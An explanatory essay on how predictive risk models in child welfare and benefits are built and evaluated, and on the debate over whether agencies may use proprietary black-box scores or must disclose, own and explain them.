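# Transparency requirements for predictive risk models in social services, and the case against proprietary black-box scoring

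## What a risk score is and how it can be hidden

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a future event is for a particular person or family. Public agencies use these models in child protection, welfare benefits and home care. The model produces a risk score for each case, often a number from 1 to 20. An official usually weighs the score with other information before deciding what to do, which agencies call decision support to distinguish it from automated decision-making.

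A high score can send an investigator to a family's home, and a low one can close a report without a visit. Officials, lawyers, researchers and parents have therefore argued over how much an agency must explain about its model, and over whether it may use one whose workings a vendor keeps secret. The models are still fairly rare in American child protection. When the federal Administration for Children and Families held a discussion to encourage their use, 21 state and local agencies attended, and only four states among them had counties with a model in use, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*

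### How an agency builds and uses a score

Americans make more than 4 million calls a year to child maltreatment hotlines, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). When someone such as a teacher or relative calls, a call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the people named and decides with a supervisor whether to send an investigator, a decision called screening. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) includes a chart of this process for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the area around Pittsburgh, where screeners have been able to consult a risk score since August 2016. The county has published its methodology, so its tool can be used to illustrate each stage.

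Developers begin building a risk model with old cases. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe rebuilding the county's model from 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one report. They attached 451 variables to each record, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, along with the allegation itself. They then kept only the 45,801 records in which screeners had ordered an investigation, so the model was trained on families whom earlier screeners had selected.

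Next the developers need a target outcome. It has to be a recorded event, and nobody has a full record of maltreatment, so the Allegheny team chose court-ordered removal from home within two years of the report. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The team dropped that prediction, partly because custody disputes generate repeated calls and partly because such calls over-represent Black children. Allegheny County states on its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model estimates the likelihood that a judge will remove the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a model trained this way predicts the system's response rather than the underlying danger. They therefore checked the scores against hospital records and found that the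 odds of a later hospital encounter for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports.

Training means finding the weights that best link the variables to the outcome in the old cases. The team trained on 70% of the records and held back the other 30% for testing. Their method, LASSO regression, penalises large weights, which reduces the weights of weak variables to zero, and it kept 126 of the 451 variables. The hotline model in *Sibyl* (2021) was built in much the same way, using LASSO regression on 461 variables to predict removal within two years. Holding records back is easy to get wrong. In the first version of Allegheny's model, siblings could be split between the training and test records, so the developers partly tested the model on families it had trained on, and the accuracy they first published was too high. They later reported the error themselves.

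The developers convert probabilities to scores by ranking all the records and dividing the ranking into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 therefore means the top 5% of records, but not that removal is nearly certain. In the test data, about 55% of the cases that scored 20 ended in a removal within two years. A report that names several children gets the highest score among them.

The agency then has to decide which scores trigger which action. Under the county's 2019 rules, a score above 17 on a report with a child of 16 or younger meant an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons. About 24% of reports met that test. The county recommended closing a report if it scored below 11 and every child was at least 12. By 2024 the county had widened this low-risk rule to scores of 1 to 12 with every child aged 7 or older, according to the Allegheny County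 Department of Human Services. An agency can change these thresholds without changing the model's weights, so someone who knows every weight still does not know what a given score will lead to. Where to set the thresholds depends on how the agency weighs needless investigations against missed cases, which *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* notes can be fatal.

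The last stage is the worker's decision. Allegheny's supervisors can override the default and do so regularly. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. If that holds widely, the rules for very high and very low scores matter more than small differences in the middle of the range.

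Agencies use similar models at other points. New York City has one to help choose which open investigations get an extra review. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, a trial used scores to draw supervisors' attention to particular families, and Idaho has planned separate modules for intake and supervision. Benefit agencies score claims to select some for fraud checks. In home care, the number is often an allowance rather than a risk score. A formula turns an assessment of a disabled person into a budget or a number of hours. The statistics differ, but a person whose hours fall has the same reason to ask how the agency calculated the figure.

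Child welfare agencies were scoring families before they used machine learning. They took up formal risk assessment in the 1990s, mostly as checklists that a worker fills in by hand, and about two thirds of US states use a version of one such tool, Structured Decision Making. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs a predictive model and so has an interest in the comparison, says that checklists have to be short, that some of their questions call for subjective judgement, that workers make mistakes in completing them, and that hardly any agency validates them on local cases. The department also cites a Californian comparison in which 74.9% of the children a model placed in the top 7% for risk entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group the checklist rated very high risk. However, a worker who has filled in a checklist knows what questions it contains,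 while a model draws on records that the worker may never have opened.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a hotline takes 10,000 reports and 100 of them end in severe harm to a child. The base rate, the share of all scored cases with the outcome, is 1%. A tool flags 500 reports as high risk, including 40 of the 100.

| | Severe harm follows | No severe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 460 | 500 |
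| Not flagged | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs. Here it is 40 out of 500, or 8%, so 92% of the flags are wrong. Yet a flagged report is eight times as likely as the average report to end in harm. A critic could honestly quote the 92% and a vendor the eightfold difference, but neither figure reflects the 60 severe cases that the tool misses.

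Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. This hypothetical tool classifies 9,480 of the 10,000 reports correctly, so it is 94.8% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024), a study conducted with an agency in the American Midwest using the records of 277 families, describes a model with 86.4% accuracy that correctly identified only 16.7% of the cases in which child and parents did not reunite. An agency could publish only the accuracy figure in the name of transparency and still mislead people about how well the model works.

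A precision figure means little without the base rate, which depends on the event the developers chose to predict. In Allegheny's 2019 test data, 47.6% of the reports that met the high-risk rule led to a removal within two years (elsewhere the same document gives about 43%). That is far higher than the 8% in the invented example, but removal was common among the test reports, all of which screeners had already sent for investigation. The county's published figures imply a base rate of roughly 20%, so flagged reports were a little more than twice as likely as average to lead to removal. In the invented example, flagged cases were eight times as likely as average to involve harm.

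Developers often report a different measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. Vaithianathan and colleagues measured about 0.76 for their model, so it ranks such a pair correctly roughly three times in four. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so a model with a respectable AUC can still produce many wrong flags. The invented tool has a precision of only 8%, but its AUC is about 0.68 when its scores are reduced to flag or no flag and ties count as half.

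### Why people cannot see how a model works

A model is a black box when the people who use it, or the people it affects, cannot follow how it turns inputs into a score. Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this in 2016, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends her scheme from models to the whole process around them.

The most obvious cause is deliberate secrecy, usually by a vendor. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property. Another cause is complexity. A random forest, for instance, combines the results of hundreds of decision trees, and even a specialist with full access may be unable to trace why one family scored higher than another. Burrell's third cause is the reader's lack of statistical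 training, which can leave a parent or caseworker unable to understand a formula that a statistician would find easy.

An agency can also hide a risk score by not saying that it uses a model. A family cannot ask for the reasons behind a score if nobody has told them it exists. Cobbe and colleagues describe a related but unintentional problem, "unwitting opacity", in which staff never thought to record how they commissioned, tested or used the system.

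Each of these barriers has a different remedy. Legislation or a contract can end a vendor's secrecy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this barrier as a policy choice that ordinary legal reform can remove. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) is less optimistic, because companies and governments both have an interest in secrecy. For complexity, it recommends interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to see how each input changes the score, but it acknowledges that they may be less accurate. The alternative is to use a second method to explain the score afterward, but this post-hoc explanation only approximates what the model did. Untrained readers need education or an independent expert to help them. An agency that has not told people about its scoring can announce it.

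Publishing the code of a model that nobody can follow achieves little, as does building a simple model and keeping it secret. For example, a trained reviewer could assess COMPAS, a score that American courts have used in sentencing, but trade secrecy prevents this. Government agencies can also keep their own formulas secret. Idaho's health department cut Medicaid support for adults with developmental disabilities and refused to give its reasons, claiming that its formulas were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the people affected, says the state had to reveal the formula early in the lawsuit.

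Allegheny's model shows how little publication alone can achieve. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a "glass-box" system because auditors can inspect its weights, but warns that a regression with thousands of variables can exceed what a person can follow. Allegheny's 126 variables are arguably enough to do that. The county prints the list of variables and supplies the weights on request. The list includes separate counts of how often people reported the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, plus a marker for any earlier report. One call last month affects all four, so no single weight shows what that call did to the score. Someone with the weights and the child's file could calculate the effect, but few parents will have both. According to the county, even the screeners who used the tool did not know which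 data went into it or how much each item counted, and some reran it with slightly different data to try to find out.

### What an agency can disclose, and to whom

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object to treating a model as either "disclosed" or "not disclosed". Someone has to choose which information to release, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. In social services the information falls roughly into four kinds, each useful to different people for different purposes.

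| | Caseworker | Family | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** the agency uses a model | Knows that an alert comes from a statistical estimate | Can ask whether a score affected the decision | Can debate whether the agency should score people at all |
| **Design:** records, target outcome, variables, weights, thresholds | Can tell which facts the score already counts and which it leaves out | Learns which records about them matter | Can question the choice of records and target outcome |
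| **Performance:** base rate, precision, missed cases, errors by group | Can judge how much a flag is worth | Can argue that a flag is weak evidence | Can compare the errors with the benefits, and one group with another |
| **Individual score and reasons** | Can notice a wrong or outdated record | Can correct the record and contest the decision | Should not receive it, since it would expose the family |

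Rystrøm and colleagues separate two duties that people often confuse. Citizens should be able to inspect the basis on which officials exercise authority, and people affected by a decision should get reasons that let them challenge it. A published list of variables partly meets the first duty, but it does very little for a mother who wants to know why an investigator came to her door.

Performance is the easiest row to fill. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an agency can publish error rates and the distribution of decisions across groups without revealing trade secrets or helping people game the system, and that an agency that cannot produce these figures fails a minimum standard. Design is harder, though not as hard as vendors tend to suggest. People cannot game a characteristic they cannot change, and most of Allegheny's variables concern the past. Disclosing some variables could still change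 behaviour. For example, a parent who learned that the model includes past use of behavioural health services might avoid treatment, whatever weight the model gives it.

Disclosure of design also has to cover the developers' judgement calls. In a 2017 report, the makers of the Allegheny tool called one of their cut-offs for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* quotes the remark, which appeared in a footnote. Outsiders could criticise the choice because the developers had published it. Where a vendor will not publish such choices, Cofone and Strandburg point to narrower audiences: an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep the material confidential.

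Withholding a score is sometimes defensible. Once Allegheny has decided to investigate a family, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so that it cannot influence their assessment. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can also hide relevant facts, deliberately or carelessly, by releasing too much information indiscriminately.

People disagree about how much of the grid an agency must fill before it may score anyone. Some think public agencies should use only models that they own and can explain. Others would let a vendor keep its model secret as long as outsiders test it. The most sceptical think no amount of disclosure justifies scoring families.

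## The view that public agencies should use only models they own and can explain

The argument for models that agencies own and can explain starts from the fact that a county uses coercive power when it sends an investigator to a family's home. Officials who coerce people owe them reasons, and those people cannot contest reasons that nobody can state. A caseworker cannot answer for a judgement if it rests on a number she cannot examine, and voters and legislators cannot correct a policy choice built into a vendor's code.

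People who accept these premises still disagree about which models agencies should be barred from using. Those who hold the strong form of the view would bar all proprietary models, while those who hold the weak form would bar only models that the agency, an auditor and a court cannot inspect. The choice between the two forms depends on what each premise is an objection to. A premise might be a good objection to a vendor's secrecy but not to complexity, or it might apply to every statistical score, including one that a county built itself and published in full.

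### Reasons that a person can contest

The legal version of the argument comes from Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). In American administrative law, an agency that acts against one person based on her circumstances must usually notify her and hear her side. An agency that makes a rule for thousands of people cannot hear each of them, so it publishes the rule, invites comments and responds to them. Citron argued that automated benefit systems decide individual cases and also make rules, without giving people the protections that apply to either.

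Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code. She imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Under federal law, a person can count as homeless while staying temporarily in someone else's home, for up to 90 days, and homeless people can qualify for a larger allotment. The software classifies this woman as not homeless. The worker may have recorded the stay with her sister wrongly, or the programmers may have written in a rule, contrary to federal policy, that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The result may also have depended on a question about whether she was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required workers to ask. She has a right to a hearing if the facts are wrong, and the public should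 have had a chance to comment on the rule if that is wrong. She does not know what to dispute because she cannot tell which happened.

Vendors' secrecy was only part of the trouble in Colorado. The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so the state's own workers could not check a case for errors. Texas's system had the same problem. Citron says the designers could have included such a record and chose not to. An agency that owned all its code still could not explain a decision if it had not recorded the facts and rules behind it.

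Citron's examples are an imperfect parallel for risk scores because she was writing mostly about software that applied eligibility rules and often made the decision by itself. No statute specifies how many earlier hotline calls make a family dangerous, so a parent cannot show that a risk model misapplied the law, as the woman in Colorado might. The parent can still show that a record is wrong or that the model leaves out something important. The constitutional protections that Citron relies on apply when government takes away someone's liberty or property. Medicaid and food stamps count as property, but it is less clear that a visit from an investigator deprives a family of liberty or property. A supporter of the view can reply that officials who chose this family over another owe it an explanation whatever the constitution requires. That seems right, but it is a claim about good government,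 and a court might not enforce it.

The demand for reasons weighs most directly against secret models, but also against complex ones if nobody can explain in words how they work. A family given a post-hoc explanation may end up disputing a reason that played no part in the score. This is partly why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models instead.

The same demand, taken further, counts against any statistical score. A family scores high because families with similar records more often had a child removed. Someone who thinks the state may coerce people only because of what they have done will not accept that as a reason, however openly the county states it. *A Practical Framework for Considering the Use of Predictive Risk Modeling* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues, 2020) discusses misgivings about applying predictive models to human behaviour and offers a framework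 to guide child welfare agencies in using them. Publishing a model's weights does not remove misgivings about prediction itself. Most supporters of public, explainable models avoid the problem by treating the score as a reason to look into a family's situation and never as a finding about it. Human screeners, after all, also draw on past cases when they decide which calls sound serious.

### Who pays to find the error

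A right to contest a score does little for people who can't afford to use it. American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due, weighing the person's interest and the likely benefit of extra procedure against the government's interests, including the cost. Experts who can explain a computer system are expensive, so Citron expected courts to refuse to grant one in most individual cases.

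She thought this calculation was wrong for software. In a hypothetical case, an expert who costs $40,000 finds a coding error that has underpaid a claimant by $1,500. For that claimant alone, the expert costs far more than the error. But if the same error has underpaid 400 people by the same amount, it has cost them $600,000, and fixing it benefits every later claimant at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at one claimant counts the full cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit.

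The reasoning applies at least as well to risk models, since a mislinked database or a badly chosen variable can affect thousands of scores. This is a strong argument against secrecy, because the expert has to see the model to find the error. But a systems analyst told Citron that deciphering Colorado's code would have been slow and expensive even if the state had released it. A simpler model would be cheaper for anyone to check.

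The calculation also gives some support to public ownership of models rather than inspection alone. The savings come only when somebody corrects the model, which an agency can do itself if it owns the model. If it licenses the model, it may have to wait for the vendor or pay for the change.

Citron's discussion of the American "No Fly" list gives another reason to let people challenge their scores. She wrote that officials might well study the matching program and fix it if a terrorist got through, but probably would not if it flagged a four-year-old. Correcting only missed cases steadily pushes a system toward flagging more people. Child protection has a similar imbalance. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report in favour of predictive models, describes the reviews that follow a critical incident, in which the next question is almost always whether the agency had prior contact with the family.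 A needless investigation seldom gets a review like that. If families cannot challenge high scores, the mistakes that reach an agency's leaders will mostly be missed cases, and the obvious response to a missed case is to flag more families.

### What a caseworker can answer for

Supporters of risk models nearly always promise that a person will make the decision. Brodsky, a former deputy secretary of Louisiana's child welfare department, writes that workers, supervisors and courts must keep responsibility for judging the facts and deciding. The accountability argument starts from that promise and is about what a worker would need to keep it.

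A screener might know that a child's father has recently been in jail and think the family's score looks too low. She has a good reason to override the score if the model leaves out jail records, but if it includes them, raising her own estimate counts the same fact twice. She needs to know what the score includes to tell which is the case, and so does a supervisor who has to write down reasons for disagreeing with a default.

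Citron argued that hearing officers tend to presume that computers are right, and that a system which gives no reasons strengthens this tendency until human oversight does little. The evidence from child protection is less alarming, since the caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts seldom changed a decision to fit the score. But a worker can ignore a score without understanding it, and one who disregards a correct warning because she doesn't know where it came from is not exercising much judgement either.

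This premise counts against complexity about as much as against secrecy. A screener with a few minutes to spend on a call gets little more from a published regression with 126 variables than from a secret model. But requiring professionals to use only instruments they can take apart would be too demanding. Doctors use blood tests whose chemistry they could not reproduce, and patients still hold them responsible for the treatment. Doctors do know what the test measures, how often it is wrong and who checked it. A caseworker could similarly know what outcome a risk score predicts, which records it is based on and its precision. An agency can provide this information for a model it doesn't own, as long as the vendor has disclosed it.

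The outcome the model predicts is the most important of those facts, because a worker who mistakes a prediction of a child's removal from home for a measure of danger will misuse the score even if she can read every weight in the model.

### Policy choices in a vendor's code

Citron also argues that programmers make policy when they change a rule while coding it, though nobody elected them or gave them authority to do so. Vendors built most of the benefit systems she studied and kept the source code closed, so the public could not see or comment on the rules, and elected officials had no complaints about them to act on. She reports that information technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard to automate, before anyone had written any code.

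Choosing what a risk model predicts is much like setting a rule for whom to investigate. The Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), the think tank that published Brodsky's report, lists future maltreatment, repeat reports and entry into foster care as possible targets. According to FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, the right choice depends on the problem a state wants to solve, and the outcome has to happen often enough to measure reliably. But investigators would visit different homes depending on the target. A model of repeat reports gives higher scores to families whom neighbours, teachers and former partners keep reporting, while a model of foster care entry gives higher scores to families resembling those from whom the courts have already taken children. A vendor could pick a target for sound statistical reasons and unintentionally decide whom a county investigates.

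The choice of records is just as political. Many states delete or restrict access to old reports, including those that screeners judged not worth investigating. Brodsky wants states to keep these reports for internal analysis, because a series of minor reports may reveal growing danger. A parent might object that an unsubstantiated accusation should not follow her for years. Legislators can settle this dispute only if vendors disclose which variables their models use. Otherwise, legislators could not tell whether a model still used information they had ordered agencies to delete.

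It is unclear whether the law already requires public comment on such choices. Citron cites a federal appeals court that found an agency had in effect adopted a rule because it had followed its own policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A county that investigated nearly every family above a certain score would look similar. Allegheny County's default looks less like a binding rule because supervisors regularly override it. State laws on rulemaking also vary.

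The democratic premise is a strong objection to secrecy about design, but it supports less than its supporters sometimes suggest. An agency can choose the target outcome, the permitted records and the thresholds in public, then hire a company to calculate the weights. Voters would have most of what they need to argue about policy even if they never saw the weights. The model's complexity hardly matters either, because a legislature can debate what a neural network should predict as easily as what a checklist should. The premise isn't an objection to scoring itself, since a written threshold is easier to debate than the habits of a hundred screeners. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the federal brief in favour of predictive models, lists "greater visibility and accountability for decisions" among their potential benefits. That is plausible if a county publishes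 its threshold, but if it keeps the threshold secret, only its own managers gain the visibility.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested how much the public could learn about six predictive programs. They filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states to find out which policy judgements the programs contained and whether the programs were useful and fair. In almost every case, the responses did not provide enough information to tell. Agencies and vendors made overly broad claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a bigger obstacle was that governments often lacked adequate records of what they wanted from a program, how they had put it into use and whether it worked. They also thought that agencies could become far more transparent, in most cases without releasing source code.

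An agency can own a model and still have no useful documents about it, so ownership alone is not a complete remedy. This supports a narrower demand, that vendors hand over their development records and that agencies keep them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that public-records laws do not directly reach the private companies that supply these systems, and that agencies often buy them in secret or with little public oversight. If only the vendor has a document, a citizen's request to the agency may not produce it.

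### What the weak and strong forms require

Put in terms of who gets what, the two forms of the view come to roughly this:

| | Weak form | What the strong form adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Family** | Notice that a score played a part, the main reasons in plain words, and a way to correct the records | A model that any expert can examine without the vendor's permission |
| **Caseworker** | The target outcome, the records the score counts, and how often a flag is wrong | A model simple enough to show how each record changed the score |
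| **Public** | The target outcome, thresholds, error rates and audit results | The full model, and an agency with the power to change it |
| **Auditor or court** | Access to the code, weights and test data, under a confidentiality order if necessary | The same access without a dispute over confidentiality |

To meet the requirement in the caseworker's row, a model must be interpretable as well as publicly owned, because a county can own a random forest that none of its staff can follow.

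The best-known statement of this view is ambiguous about how much it would ban. In October 2017 the AI Now Institute, then based at New York University, recommended that core public agencies, including those responsible for welfare, "should no longer use 'black box'" systems. Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017) add in *AI Now 2017 Report* that this includes "the unreviewed or unvalidated use of" pre-trained models, systems licensed from vendors and processes created in-house. If "unreviewed or unvalidated" applies to the whole list, an agency could license a vendor's model once somebody had reviewed and validated it. If the phrase applies only to pre-trained models, the ban is much wider. The milder reading fits better with the next sentence, in which they ask that "at a minimum" such systems be open to public auditing, testing and review.

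Kate Crawford, one of the institute's founders, held a similar view at the time. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, she wanted the same due process for algorithmic decisions as for human ones, but said that agencies could disclose information about a system and its performance without disclosing the code. The most quoted call to end black boxes is therefore probably closer to the weak form than to a ban on proprietary models. It is stricter than the weak form in one respect, because it would require auditing by the public, and an auditor who reports privately to the agency would not meet that requirement.

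Including in-house systems also matters, because a rule against vendors' models would not have stopped Idaho's health department from keeping its own formula secret. A company can also own a model and publish all of it. Legal ownership is only a rough guide to what matters, which is what people can see and what the agency can change.

Some of the strongest supporters of prediction now accept much of this view. Brodsky urges states to use explainable methods "whenever possible", so that the public as well as staff can understand the tools, but does not say who would check a vendor's claim that it wasn't possible. She also asks for independent review and regular public reporting, but a company could pass every review she recommends by letting outsiders test its scores, without showing anyone how the model produced them. On the question of who will own the model, FREOPP says that an agency should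 keep ownership of its policies, its implementation decisions and its accountability for the results, while outside partners may help to develop and maintain the model. It does not say who should own the code.

Supporters of the strong form distrust arrangements that depend on a vendor's cooperation. They can cite Bunnell (2021), who argues that strong trade-secret protection in the courts and weak state records laws may let seriously flawed algorithms escape scrutiny. A right of inspection is also hard for a parent to use, because the parent needs a lawyer, the lawyer needs an expert, and the vendor can dispute the terms of access at each step. A ban on proprietary models is much easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether the county has published its model. But Bunnell stops short of a ban and proposes an independent state or local commission on algorithmic transparency, designed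 to resist capture by the industry it regulates. Such a commission would spare families the cost of an inspection, which is probably the weak form's most serious practical defect.

The main objection to the strong form of this view is that a small county may have no statisticians, so its only choices could be a vendor's model or no model. Some supporters would accept having no model. Building a model publicly may also be less difficult than vendors imply. FREOPP says that a state with accessible data and clear objectives can often get from concept to pilot within a year, and that most models use records the agency already holds. FREOPP wants states to adopt these tools, so its timetable may be optimistic. Even so, a state could commission the work it describes from a university and then own the resulting model.

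The weak form has its own difficulty, because "inspect" could mean reading a model or only testing it. An auditor with full access to a short regression can read it and say why a family scored 18. With the same access to a random forest, she can run test cases, measure its errors and compare groups, but she may still be unable to explain the score. Requiring a model that auditors can read this way would exclude some models that an agency owns outright. If testing is enough, the auditor could do much of the work without seeing the code.

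## The view that a vendor may keep a model secret if outsiders test it

Supporters of this view would let a vendor keep its model secret if outsiders can check how often the score is wrong, which groups it is most often wrong about, and whether the agency treats similar cases alike. They argue that if an auditor can answer those questions, a county gains little from seeing the model's weights, and that forcing vendors to publish them could do real harm.

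*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict from reading it what a program will do. In machine learning, the code may show only how the model was trained, because the rule that scores people is learned from the data. A reader also cannot tell whether the agency applied the published rule in her own case. A parent in Allegheny County, for example, can ask for the model's weights, but she has to trust that they produced the score the screener saw.

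Kroll and colleagues would replace that trust with cryptography. Before it scores anyone, the agency publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but would no longer match if anyone changed a weight. With each score, the agency issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced the score without learning the weights. An overseer would then know that the agency had fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everybody, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. But the proofs would be just as valid for a bad rule, such as a model that predicted removals when the county cared about injuries. Designers also have to build these tools in from the start, so they are little help with a product a county has already bought.

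Ordinary testing is a much simpler substitute. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls that claim unsubstantiated. Kroll and colleagues do not support it either, describing black-box evaluation as the least powerful available method. Their point about code is also weaker for a regression like Allegheny's. The training code would tell a reader little, but the list of variables and weights is the scoring rule, and a statistician can read it.

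### What secrecy is worth to a vendor

Vendors must spend money on preparing data, testing and maintenance before they can sell a model. If a rival could copy the finished weights, it could charge less, and the next vendor might not build a model at all. Wexler notes in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that a 2014 Supreme Court decision made software harder to patent, and she expects developers to rely more on trade secrecy as a result. At least 21 states have written a trade-secret privilege into their rules of evidence.

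Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, replies that secrecy is only one way to reward investment. Governments can also use grants, prizes, tax incentives or a period of exclusive rights, and they can require disclosure in return for most of these. She writes about police and court technology, where government is the main buyer and can pay for openness directly. That is at least as true of a hotline model, since hardly anyone but a child welfare agency would want one. Copied weights may also be worth less than vendors fear, because a model fitted to one county's families and records needs refitting elsewhere. A company that sells the same product to many states has more to lose, and it would presumably raise its price or leave the market if it had to publish the model.

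A valuable secret can still be shared with some people. A court can issue a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. According to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Protective Orders Governing Discovery Model Protective Order* (2025), such orders protect trade secrets and speed up disclosure, because prosecutors no longer have to redact each item. Wexler therefore argues that trade-secret holders should have no power to withhold evidence from criminal defendants, and that courts should use only these orders to protect the secrets.

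Some vendors refuse to disclose their source code even under a protective order. In 2015 a California court sentenced Billy Ray Johnson to life without parole, largely on the basis of DNA analysis by a program called TrueAllele. Ram reports that the program's creator would not let the defence examine the source code, even after Johnson's lawyer offered to sign a protective order, and that the judge admitted the results anyway. A vendor might answer that code can leak despite such an order. *Law Enforcement Privilege*, an article about police secrets, suggests a sensible way to test that claim. The judge asks what safeguards the holder of the secret already uses, and orders disclosure if a protective order can match them. A vendor that already shows its code to contractors under a confidentiality agreement would have trouble explaining why it can't show the code to an expert bound by a court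 order.

Wexler limits her argument to criminal cases, whereas child protection and benefits disputes are mostly civil. That may not matter much, since courts in patent cases often make companies show source code to a competitor's experts under a protective order, even when only money is at stake. The bigger obstacle is that a protective order requires a lawsuit, and most families a county scores will never be in one. Somebody therefore has to arrange confidential access before any family complains.

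### Who could game a score

Risk models estimate something hard to measure from proxies that are easier to record. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes how people change their behaviour to get a better result from such models, and how the models' owners adjust them in response. A published list of warning signs could start this cycle and make a model less accurate.

Kroll and colleagues point out that people have reason to manipulate a proxy when they stand to gain more than they lose by doing so. Families have few such opportunities, because most of the variables in a model like Allegheny's concern the past. A mother could avoid treatment or leave a partner's name off a form, but she would go without help or risk making a false statement, and the score matters only if someone reports her. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) finds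 that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. If a father stops drinking because he knows it counts against him, his children are safer and the lower score is correct.

The caller is probably the person best placed to manipulate a hotline model. Allegheny's model counts recent reports, so a former partner in a custody dispute could raise a family's score by calling several times. Secrecy gives little protection against this, since most people would guess that repeated calls look bad. The agency could do more by counting one person's calls about the same incident only once.

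Fraud detection is different because claimants supply much of the information themselves. Someone who knows that a benefits model flags claims above a certain amount can claim slightly less. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits. If the authorities published the signs they look for, cheats would avoid them and the signs would stop being useful. This is a good reason to keep some thresholds and combinations of signs secret, but a poor reason to leave fixed characteristics, such as a claimant's age or nationality, off a published list of variables. An agency can also check some claims at random, so that no pattern of answers guarantees that a claim will go unchecked. Home care falls in between, because a disabled person has a reason to describe her worst day but an assessor usually meets her.

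In all of these programmes, the danger comes from disclosing the model to people who might cheat, and an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement is not one of them.

### Whose records a disclosure could expose

An agency that released its training records could expose thousands of families, even with names removed, because a few details such as postal code, sex and month of birth can identify someone. Publishing the weights is much safer. Allegheny's 126 weights summarise tens of thousands of records, so it would be hard to recover any one child's history from them. More complex models can retain traces of individual records, and an agency would need to test for that before releasing one. Tables of error rates can also identify people if a group contains only two or three families, but agencies can merge or leave out small groups.

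Privacy is a harder problem when a family asks about its own score, because a child's score may draw on the records of several adults. A caseworker who tells a mother that her boyfriend's psychiatric treatment raised the score reveals his medical history, and one who tells her that the school made three of the reports may identify the callers. The agency might have to name only a category of record, or show the full explanation to a lawyer who is barred from sharing it. These limits apply whoever owns the model, and they have no bearing on whether the vendor may hide the weights, because the weights don't contain anyone's medical history.

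### The opacity of human judgement

A call screener without a model also makes decisions that outsiders cannot follow, and any reasons she gives afterwards may not be what moved her. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the investor Vijay Pande as saying that human intelligence "always has been" a black box. The think tank opposes transparency rules that nobody would impose on people, and suggests error analysis or proof of procedural regularity for complex algorithms that make important decisions.

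There is some evidence that the public applies a double standard. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), reporting on the work for the British Psychological Society, writes that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

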